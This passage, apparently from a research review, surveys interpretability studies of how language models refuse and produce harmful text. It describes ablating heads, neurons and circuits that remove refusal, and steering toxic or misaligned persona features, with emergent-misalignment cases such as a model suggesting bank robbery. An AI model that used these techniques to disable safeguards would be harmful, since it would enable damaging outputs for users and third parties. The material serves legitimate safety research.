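Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole text, so each term is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

A head scores highly if patching it makes the refusal more likely relative to the helpful reply. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched value, but that value is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

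This removes the need to choose a list of refusing tokens, but the score is still based on two fixed texts, so a head that makes the model refuse in different words may score low. The opening may also still dominate the score, because the model computes each token's probability given the earlier words of the reply. After "I'm sorry, but", the rest of a refusal is likely regardless of what the patched head does.

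Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this ranking with four others. The first used attribution patching to estimate the same score, and the second set each head to zero instead of patching it. The third ranked heads by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on each head's activation at the end of the reply, and the fourth was random. They then intervened on the top-ranked heads while the model answered harmless prompts, and measured how often it refused. They counted a reply as a refusal only if a judge model gave it full marks for hesitation, relevance and fluency.

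The table gives success rates for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each rate is an average over 120 combinations of intervention strength and number of heads.

| Model and intervention on the chosen heads | Patching | Attribution patching | Zeroing | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: add the harmful-minus-harmless difference | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
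| Qwen: replace with the harmful average | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen: apply a learned edit | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| OLMo: add the harmful-minus-harmless difference | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo: replace with the harmful average | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| OLMo: apply a learned edit | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

These averages understate the differences between rankings, because some of the settings intervene on every head, and then the ranking makes no difference.

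In Qwen, zeroing did far worse than patching, and with one intervention it did worse than choosing heads at random. This is probably because the experimenters zeroed heads on the harmless prompt. A head that signals harm may do almost nothing on a prompt about flowers, so removing its output there changes little, whereas patching adds the missing signal. Zeroing the same head on the bomb prompt might have shown that it mattered.

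In OLMo, the probe did best with two of the three interventions. Its lead over patching was small when the experimenters added the difference (0.58 against 0.55), and it did clearly worse when they replaced each head's output with the average. With the learned edit, even random heads slightly outperformed the patched ones, probably because training the edit can make up for a poor choice of heads. The probe may also be better than it appeared in Qwen, because fifty pairs leave about 20 examples for measuring each probe's accuracy, so many of the model's heads must tie.

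The best settings made the models refuse 40% to 80% of new harmless requests. One steered model called peace "a noble and important goal" and declined to write a speech promoting it. On some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked equally well, so a good ranking doesn't show that only the top heads can cause a refusal.

### Disabling one head at a time

An earlier paper, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), looked for heads that refusal depends on by disabling each head in turn on a harmful request and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Disabling the head with the largest effect raised the share of harmful requests answered by Llama-2-7b-chat from 4% to 64%, and by Vicuna, another model built on Llama 2, from 27% to 55%.

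They disabled heads either by shrinking their output almost to nothing or by making them give equal weight to every position they could attend to. Equal weighting consistently damaged refusal more. A head altered this way still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a blend of the whole prompt that it would rarely produce normally. In Li and Janson's terms, this may be spoofing as well as deletion, so some of the effect could come from false information rather than the loss of a safety signal.

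*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) got much weaker results by patching in natural values. The experimenters took a head's output from a prompt the model answered and inserted it, at the final token only, while the model processed a prompt it had refused. The strongest heads reversed 3 of 49 needless refusals. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests, but with so small a sample, a patch that worked on a quarter of such requests would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

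### Copying neurons from a safety-trained model

The replacement value can also come from a different model running on the same prompt. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with pretrained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They trained each on ordinary dialogues, then on pairs of replies in which the less harmful one was preferred. This training only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons, so each neuron in the safety-trained model has an exact counterpart in the earlier ones.

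Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two trained models while they processed the same replies. They then tested the top neurons with dynamic activation patching:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the prompt and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the model without safety training on the same text, with those neurons set to the stored values.
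3. Add the token it produces to the text.
4. Repeat both runs on the longer text until the reply ends.

Refreshing the values at every token lets the test pick up effects that build up during a reply.

They patched 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, and scored replies with a cost model that gives lower scores to safer text. They report that patching restores over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, but the figure depends on the calculation. By their scores, patching closed 102% of the gap between the two models for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts. On HarmBench, another such set, it closed 81%, 82% and 71%. When they patched the same neurons into the models without dialogue training, the shares on BeaverTails were 63% to 67%.

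Patching randomly chosen neurons had no effect, but this control is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose the safety neurons because their activations changed most in training, so patching them alters the run a lot, while patching random neurons mostly replaces activations with similar ones. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of neurons. The method also can't find a neuron that refusal depends on if safety training didn't change its activation.

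*Perturbation Probing* (2026) found large effects from a much smaller set, 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Ablating them reduced the gap between refusing and complying logits by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Inserting the selected neurons' values from harmful prompts made the model refuse all six benign prompts tested. But the most common result of ablating them, in 57% of cases, was that a warning about harm replaced the refusal. The neurons therefore affect whether the model uses its standard refusal, but they may have much less influence on whether it gives dangerous help.

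### From harm features to refusal features

The network that finds learned features is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation $z$ as

$$z = \sum_f A_f v_f + b + \epsilon$$

where $A_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $v_f$ is its fixed direction, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To intervene on a feature, a researcher changes $A_f$ and puts the altered sum back into the model.

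Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features for harm act on features for refusal. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then ranked them by attribution patching. Attribution patching did much worse without that first step, which Yeo and colleagues think is because the method relies on the first output token.

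They repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Some features appeared in all seven, and they labelled these refusal features. They labelled the rest harm features, since these varied with the kind of harm. They then set the harm features to a negative multiple of their usual strength and measured what happened to the refusal features at the end of the prompt:

| Features changed | Gemma: weakening of refusal features | Gemma: drop in probability of "I" | Llama: weakening of refusal features | Llama: drop in probability of "I" |
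|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm features | 48% | 0.71 | 51% | 0.37 |
| Random features | 5% | 0.06 | 19% | 0.04 |

The random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of harm features, so the number of features can't explain the difference. The directions of the features might, because all the harm and refusal features came from a shortlist of features close to the refusal direction. Making one of them negative moves the residual stream against that direction, which weakens any later feature close to it, even if the model has computed nothing about harm. Random features equally close to the refusal direction would have been a better control. The labels are also uncertain, because a feature that responds to every category of harm could represent harm in general.

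The negative values are also a problem because these features normally have a strength of zero or more. A negative strength therefore puts the model in a state that the autoencoder would never represent, rather than one where harm is absent.

In Llama, changing the harm features weakened the refusal features by half, but that wasn't enough to stop most refusals.

Yeo and colleagues also compared feature strengths on disguised harmful requests and on plainly worded versions that the models refused. When the disguise worked, refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. Harm features were only 10% weaker in Llama, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place. In Gemma, harm features were 49% weaker, so the finding may not hold for every model.

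Some features that drive refusal have little to do with the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposed a small model's activations with an autoencoder that keeps 50 of 32,768 features active. Several features made up the refusal direction, but only one had the causal effect, and it produced the opening token "As". A test that scored only the first token would make such a feature look like the source of the whole refusal.

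The way researchers choose features can also confuse harmfulness with refusal. Joad and colleagues looked for features that are active more often on harmful prompts the model refuses than on benign ones it answers. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so this method would select features related to either. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) removes features in sets, which matters if several can have the same effect.

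### How many parts write the refusal direction

Most of these searches covered only heads or only neurons. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, included both by treating the attention step and the MLP step in each layer as two separate parts. They started with a refusal direction that has a strong effect when removed from the residual stream at one layer. They then removed it from the outputs of the earlier parts instead, and stopped intervening on parts one by one as long as the effect on replies remained.

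Between 10 and 13 parts remained in each of four models, out of 27 to 39. Removing the direction from only these parts reproduced 88% to 101% of the original effect. Siu and colleagues also tried the parts they had dropped:

| Model | Share of earlier parts kept | Effect using the kept parts | Effect using the dropped parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
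| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The last column shows the more informative test. In Gemma and Phi, the dropped parts did almost nothing, so the search had found nearly everything that mattered for this direction. In Qwen, they still produced about a third of the effect, so a list of parts can be sufficient without being the only one that would work.

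In all four models, attention steps made the largest single contributions to the refusal direction, while MLP steps made smaller contributions across more layers. Two MLP steps in Qwen made negative contributions on average, but Siu and colleagues kept both because leaving either out made the intervention noticeably less effective.

This experiment removes one direction from each part's output and leaves the rest intact, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole part stopped working. In Phi, removing the direction from every earlier part lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 22.4 points. Removing it only from the chosen parts, and from only about half of the stream's coordinates, lowered the score by 2.0 points. An experimenter who used only the broader intervention would have found it hard to distinguish a loss of refusal from general damage.

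### Refusal before and after safety training

Models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found refusal rates on BeaverTails of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B. They then searched each model for a refusal circuit, meaning a small set of parts that can produce refusals without the rest of the model.

Their method gives every row of every MLP weight matrix an on-off switch and trains the switches while the weights stay fixed. In simplified form, it minimises

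$$\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{circuit}) + \beta\,L_{\text{comply}}(\text{rest}) + \lambda\,\text{size}(\text{circuit})$$

The first term rewards a circuit that produces refusals when all other MLP rows are turned off. The second rewards the rest of the model for complying with harmful requests when the circuit is turned off, and the third keeps the circuit small.

The resulting circuits used less than 1% of the rows. With only the circuit switched on, all three models refused 100% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, and with only the circuit off, they refused none. On HarmBench, switching the circuit off raised the rate of harmful replies from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen rows had a much smaller effect.

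Yu and colleagues conclude that safety training builds on circuits that already exist. The perfect scores don't quite establish this, because the training objective includes no harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would satisfy it. The search is also very flexible, since Llama 3 8B has about a million of these switches, and training them against a target behaviour may create a refusal mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with non-linear maps. Separate searches on the same model produced circuits that shared only 26% of their parts, which could mean that the model has several refusal circuits or that many combinations of switches can imitate one. A comparison with random switches doesn't settle this, because those switches weren't trained. Switches trained to produce some arbitrary behaviour would be a better comparison.

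Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence by restricting safety training to the circuit's rows and comparing this with training an equal number of random rows. In Llama, the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench averaged 5.5% over four runs with the circuit's rows and 20.3% with random rows. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. The circuit's rows are therefore good targets for training refusal, even if the model doesn't rely on them before that training.

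Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, applied the same method to models before and after instruction tuning. They selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activations differed most between harmful and benign prompts, then set those activations to zero. In eight tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, refusals fell by 36% to 98% relative to their original rate. In the untuned versions, they found neurons in similarly late layers, but changing them mostly altered the content of the reply. Herring and colleagues infer that tuning causes neurons that already distinguish harmful prompts to control whether the model refuses.

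Their untuned models leave little room to see an effect, though, because four of the eight refused 6% of prompts or fewer to begin with. Refusal rates fell after the intervention in the two models that refused most, from 35.4% to 21.2% in Qwen 2.5 72B and from 20.2% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The rate also fell in Llama 3.1 70B, from 12.1% to 3.0%. These results are at least as consistent with a weak mechanism in the larger untuned models as with no mechanism.

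### One part writes refusal and another opposes it

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines why Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and Indian languages, often answers harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English. Signs of harm in the middle layers were similar across languages, so the study looked for the cause in the late layers that produce the refusal.

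It measured each part's effect on the refusing token's logit in two ways. It multiplied the part's output by the final matrix to get the direct effect, and multiplied the part's activation by the logit's gradient to estimate the total effect. The gradient method attributed almost all of the effect to the last layer, where the experts raised the logit (+9.5) and attention lowered it (−8.9). The direct method gave the same signs in that layer, but also a large negative contribution from the previous layer's experts (−3.0), which the gradient method put near zero.

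The experimenters then changed these parts and counted how many harmful requests went from an answer to a clear refusal. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

| Change in the last layer | Answers that became refusals | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce the attention output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
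| Double the experts' output | 50% (six prompts, poor text) | 2.16 |
| Edit or remove the highest-scoring heads | 0% to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Halving the attention output also caused the model to refuse only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. This is good evidence that attention in the last layer suppresses refusal. It evidently has other functions too, because a stronger reduction produced fewer refusals and much worse text. The results for individual heads are less certain because the token limit cut off most of those replies before they reached an answer, so the edits might have had effects that the experiment couldn't record.

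The pattern partly recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. The gradient method found a writer at +10.2 and an attention opposer seven layers earlier at −10.2, while the direct method gave attention a contribution near zero. This difference is expected if the opposer acts through later components, because the direct method omits those effects. Strengthening the writer raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but strengthening it further broke the model's text. The evidence for the opposer comes mainly from the gradient estimate.

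### Where the studies agree, and why they differ

The best-supported finding shared by these studies is that signals about harm influence later components that produce the refusal. Yeo and colleagues found this with features, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found it by adding a harm direction throughout the reply. *From Detection to Refusal* found it with heads and neurons in six models. Its detection heads are those whose attention shifts most towards the harmful word when it replaces a harmless one, and its refusal heads are those that write most strongly along the refusal direction during the reply. Zeroing either the detection heads or a set of MLP neurons weakened what the refusal heads wrote.

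*From Detection to Refusal* reports that removing neurons had a larger effect than removing attention heads. But the comparison was between up to 3% of neurons and up to 5% of heads, and those percentages don't measure equal amounts of computation. Siu and colleagues' 28% to 48% and Herring and colleagues' 0.1% aren't directly comparable either, because a single MLP step contains thousands of neurons, so a mechanism that covers a third of the steps could still involve very few neurons. Searching only MLP neurons also can't show that attention is unimportant.

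Models differ in which circuits produce refusal, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* argues that this depends partly on the post-training method. But some of the sharpest disagreements concern a single model. Zhou and colleagues greatly weakened refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat by disabling one head, while *Refusal mechanisms* reports that the same model still refused strongly after six heads were ablated. Those six heads were chosen with a sufficiency test on harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues instead tested necessity, choosing the head whose loss most changed the output on a harmful request. They also disabled it by forcing its attention to be equal across tokens, so the replacement value may account for some of the difference.

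Two studies also got different results on the untuned Qwen 2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues eliminated its refusals on BeaverTails, while Herring and colleagues barely reduced them on a different set of prompts. Both set MLP parts to zero, so the replacement value can't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues switched off about eight times as large a share and had trained their selection to stop refusals. Herring and colleagues chose neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts, but Galeone and colleagues' experiments show that such a difference can reveal little about whether a neuron controls refusal. Herring and colleagues' result therefore isn't strong evidence that the untuned model has no refusal mechanism.

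The scoring method can change the conclusion of a single experiment. Herring and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and found that refusals fell sharply in the tuned Llama models. When they used StrongREJECT to measure harmful help, the Llama scores rose by an average of only 6%, compared with 31% for Qwen. Many of the Llama replies apparently no longer contained a refusal but were still not very useful to someone planning harm. The phrase search also overcounted refusals in another case. When they subtracted a direction from the whole residual stream of Qwen 2.5 72B at full strength, the text became highly repetitive, and the search counted 98% of the replies as refusals.

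## Components that produce harmful text

When an intervention stops a model from refusing and harmful text follows, the intervention has removed a barrier, but other parts of the network wrote the text. A small example shows why experiments on refusal can't find those parts. Let $R$ be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it answers, and let $C$ be the harmfulness of the answer it would write. The harm in the reply is then

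$$\text{harm} = (1 - R)\,C$$

Setting $R$ to 0 exposes $C$ without changing it, and changing $C$ has no visible effect while $R$ is 1. To find the causes of harmful content, a researcher therefore has to use prompts the model answers, or bypass refusal first, and then test whether an intervention changes what the model writes. The researcher also has to check fluency, topic and length, because a garbled, off-topic or truncated reply will usually get a low harm score too.

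### Damaging harmful writing and refusal separately

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested harmful writing apart from refusal by setting individual weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. Unlike a patch, this changes the network for every input. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W) = W \cdot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}$$

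where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful reply, which rises as the reply becomes less probable. A strongly negative score predicts that removing the weight will make the reply less probable, using the same straight-line estimate as attribution patching. Orgad and colleagues spared any weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model.

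Removing weights linked to harmful text sharply lowered harm scores, even in models that could no longer refuse. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have this effect. When the weights were chosen using only malware requests, removing them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Removing a different set of weights weakened refusal but left harmful writing intact, so the two abilities can be disabled separately.

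StrongREJECT scores fell partly because the altered models became less fluent. When they couldn't refuse, they often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, which StrongREJECT scores low. They still did well on most general tests, so they hadn't lost fluency in general. The removed weights therefore seem necessary for fluent answers to harmful requests, but removing them doesn't make the model write fluent, harmless answers instead. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies, so much of the underlying knowledge must have remained.

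Alignment training seems to make the ability to write harmful text easier to separate from other abilities. Reducing harmful replies generally reduced general ability more in pretrained versions of the models than in aligned ones. Orgad and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, and could damage harmful writing independently of refusal only in those trained on preferences between replies.

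### Causal mediation of harmful generation

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, searched for the responsible components with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the prompt's effect on the output passes through a component. They tested six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came in pairs that differed by a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt with one component $M$ set to its value from the harmless prompt, and computed

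$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = |P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}}| - |P^*_{\text{harm}}(M) - P_{\text{safe}}|$$

Each $P$ is a probability distribution over the next token, and the star marks the patched run. The vertical bars denote the sum of absolute differences over the vocabulary, a distance between 0 and 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the prediction towards the one for the harmless prompt.

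The effects were near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last layer:

| Component patched | Model | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 20, 22 and 24, bomb and book prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.11, 0.26 and 0.13 |
| Layer 27, same prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −0.08 |
| Late MLP steps | Qwen 2.5 7B | about 0.15 |
| Late MLP steps | Qwen 2.5 3B | about 0.25 |
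| Late MLP steps | Llama 3.2 3B | about 0.01 |
| Small blocks of neurons | All six | on the order of 0.0001 |

Most attention steps had effects near zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP steps produce both the harmful content and a signal of its harmfulness, and that a small set of neurons in the last layer uses this signal to gate whether the model outputs the content or refuses.

Patching whole MLP steps had a statistically significant effect, but patching individual blocks of neurons did not. This is what one would expect if many neurons each contributed a little. If a small gate were responsible, a few blocks should have had large effects.

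A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the layer-by-layer results measure. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing the hidden states at every position in a layer. If the patch replaced the full residual stream, everything after it would match the harmless run, and the effect would be as large as possible at every layer, including the last. Effects near or below zero imply that the patch replaced less than this or inserted values that didn't line up with the right positions or layers.

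It is also doubtful that the score measures harmfulness. Replies about a bomb and a book use different words, so a patch that changes only the topic can have a positive effect. In a tuned model that refuses the bomb request and answers the book request, moving towards the harmless prediction could even mean weakening a refusal. Patches at layers 22 and 24 changed the most probable token for the bomb prompt from "calor" to "shelter". Neither token clearly begins a refusal or an answer, though Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as a bypass of safety guardrails. In their one experiment on full replies, steering late layers towards harmlessness improved the model's defence by about 4%, but this result also concerns refusal more than the content of harmful answers.

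### Choosing heads by necessity and sufficiency

Toxic language, such as insults and slurs, is easier to study separately from refusal because models often continue toxic text without refusing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, looked for attention heads that are both necessary and sufficient for it. Let $Z$ be 1 when a head carries a toxic signal, let $Y$ be 1 when the text is toxic, and let $Y(z)$ be the value $Y$ would take if an intervention set $Z$ to $z$. The probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of both together (PNS) are

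$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(0)=0 \mid Z=1, Y=1\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(1)=1 \mid Z=0, Y=0\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(0)=0 \text{ and } Y(1)=1\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that switching the signal off would have prevented toxic text, given that the signal was on and the text was toxic. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that switching the signal on would have caused toxic text, given that it was off and the text was not toxic. Suppose that 30 of 100 prompts lead to toxic text only when the signal is on, 20 always do, and 50 never do. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is then 0.30. If the signal is naturally on for half the prompts in each group, 25 prompts have the signal on and produce toxic text, and 15 of them would not with it off, so PN is 0.60. Another 40 have the signal off and produce non-toxic text, and 15 of them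 would produce toxic text with it on, so PS is 0.375.

Wang and colleagues don't measure these probabilities by switching heads on and off. Instead, they fit a regression that predicts whether a sentence is toxic from the head's activation and from 32 numbers summarising the context that all the heads share. They then rank heads by a lower bound on the logarithm of PNS, which simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(u_i^2 + 2u_i v_i\right)$$

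For sentence $i$, $u_i$ is the head's contribution to the prediction and $v_i$ is the context's, each measured from its average. $\sigma^2$ is the variance the regression leaves unexplained. Since $u^2 + 2uv = (u+v)^2 - v^2$, the score measures how much the head adds to the variation in predicted toxicity beyond what the context provides.

The selection step is therefore closer to a probe with a correction for context than to a causal test. Wang and colleagues say that computing PNS exactly is infeasible because it requires counterfactuals. But activation patching can supply those counterfactuals, so the main obstacle is the computation needed to patch every head. They also say they don't claim full causal identification.

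The causal test comes when they steer the chosen heads. They shift each head's output by a multiple of the average difference between non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. As a comparison, they apply the same kind of shift to heads chosen by the accuracy of a linear probe. The table averages their results over four models and three datasets:

| Heads steered | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Perplexity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
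|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 12.7 | 1.65 |
| Chosen by probe accuracy | 0.246 | 14.3 | 1.47 |
| Chosen by PNS score | 0.220 | 13.4 | 1.60 |

A classifier scored toxicity and a judge model scored fluency. Steering the PNS heads gave the lowest toxicity in all 12 combinations and reduced fluency slightly on average. But steering the probe-selected heads achieved about two-thirds of that toxicity reduction, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the new selection method. Wang and colleagues report a toxicity reduction up to 5.34% greater than the baselines'. That figure is the largest gap between the two selection methods in percentage points, for Qwen on one dataset.

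Human ratings of 60 texts from Llama 3 8B agree with the direction of these results. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184 with the PNS heads and to 0.203 with the probe-selected heads. Fluency also fell, from 1.89 to 1.79 and 1.75 respectively. The difference in toxicity between the two selection methods is about one text in 60, which is too small to show that one is better.

Stronger steering made the text much less fluent. With 72 heads and twice the usual strength, Llama's toxicity fell from 0.475 to 0.011, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 29.9 and the fluency score fell to 0.45. In Mistral 7B, steering 18 heads cut toxicity to 0.046 and raised perplexity from 9.4 to 71.8. These near-zero toxicity scores mostly reflect broken text. The results at moderate settings are better evidence that toxicity itself changed, although a fluent reply that avoided the subject would also get a low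 toxicity score. These experiments only steer away from toxicity, so they don't test whether the heads are sufficient to cause it.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

A model can also write harmful text without being asked. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad data about one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. In another case, after GPT-4o learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

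A lack of refusal doesn't explain this behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a separate team at OpenAI, also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, which affected it about as much as it did the ordinary model.

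To find the internal cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream of the original GPT-4o and had a judge model grade the answers.
4. They adjusted the strength for the most promising features so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

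The strongest feature, "toxic persona," is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain. Lowering it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that lowering the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal advice.

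The limit on incoherence matters because garbled text can look misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, misalignment and incoherence rose together, even when the data was harmless. Among models below their incoherence limits, misalignment was under 1%. OpenAI also notes that when steering with the toxic persona feature was strong enough to cause misalignment, answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

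Raising different features also produced different kinds of bad answers, which a general loss of fluency would not explain. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. This is good evidence that the features affect content, although they also change style.

In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the features that change most during fine-tuning need not cause the misalignment. They instead ranked features by attribution patching, using each feature's average value as the replacement, and compared aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. More of the top 100 features in this ranking could steer misalignment than of the 100 whose activations changed most. Raising the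 strongest, a "provocative" feature, increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation of users' beliefs by 40%. It also produced aggressive and extreme language, so some of the increase in misalignment may reflect tone.

Raising and lowering the same feature can also have very unequal effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the feature whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. This "assistant persona" feature is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Raising it in the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. But several of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when lowered in the original model. OpenAI describes these features as protective and the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment.

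### Raising and lowering features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment in four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then chose 25 to 39 features per model whose activations had changed and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge also found it reasonably coherent, and limited incoherent answers to 10% when raising features:

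| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned after raising the best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4% to 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% to 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% to 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% to 26.7% | 16.3% |

These are the best results from a search, and only about 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment. At their best steering strengths, the chosen features still averaged 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same pool. The published averages for this comparison don't include Gemma 3, the model with the largest effect. Some of Gemma 3's steered answers also included a statement that their cruel plans were hypothetical.

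Lowering a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. But the features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best ones to lower. In Qwen and Gemma 2, lowering the strongest feature didn't consistently restore good behaviour across the three kinds of training data. The refusal heads in Llama 2 showed the same pattern, in which components that are sufficient to cause a behaviour aren't always necessary for it.

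Vetter and colleagues could also restore good behaviour by raising features that fine-tuning had suppressed. Raising a feature for claiming to be an assistant cut Llama's misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% after medical training. In Gemma 2, raising a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%. Neither method made the fine-tuned models more coherent, so better fluency doesn't explain the improvement. A change of tone might explain some of it, especially for the politeness feature.

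### Removing a persona during training

If the examples used to find a persona direction contain different text, the direction can also reflect differences in topic and wording. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this by running Qwen 2.5 14B on the same reply twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Any differences in activation over the reply therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a small subspace before any fine-tuning on bad data.

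Adding this subspace's signal to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 45.4% as the dose increased, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. When Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers dropped from 27.7% to 0.0%. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the model hadn't avoided misalignment by writing nonsense. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left 27.5% of answers misaligned.

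But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may therefore not have separated broad misalignment from bad advice in general, although Nadaf notes that this score comes from the same alignment ratings, so it isn't independent evidence. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace appears more important for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it, but the weaker result could also mean that removal works less well at that stage.

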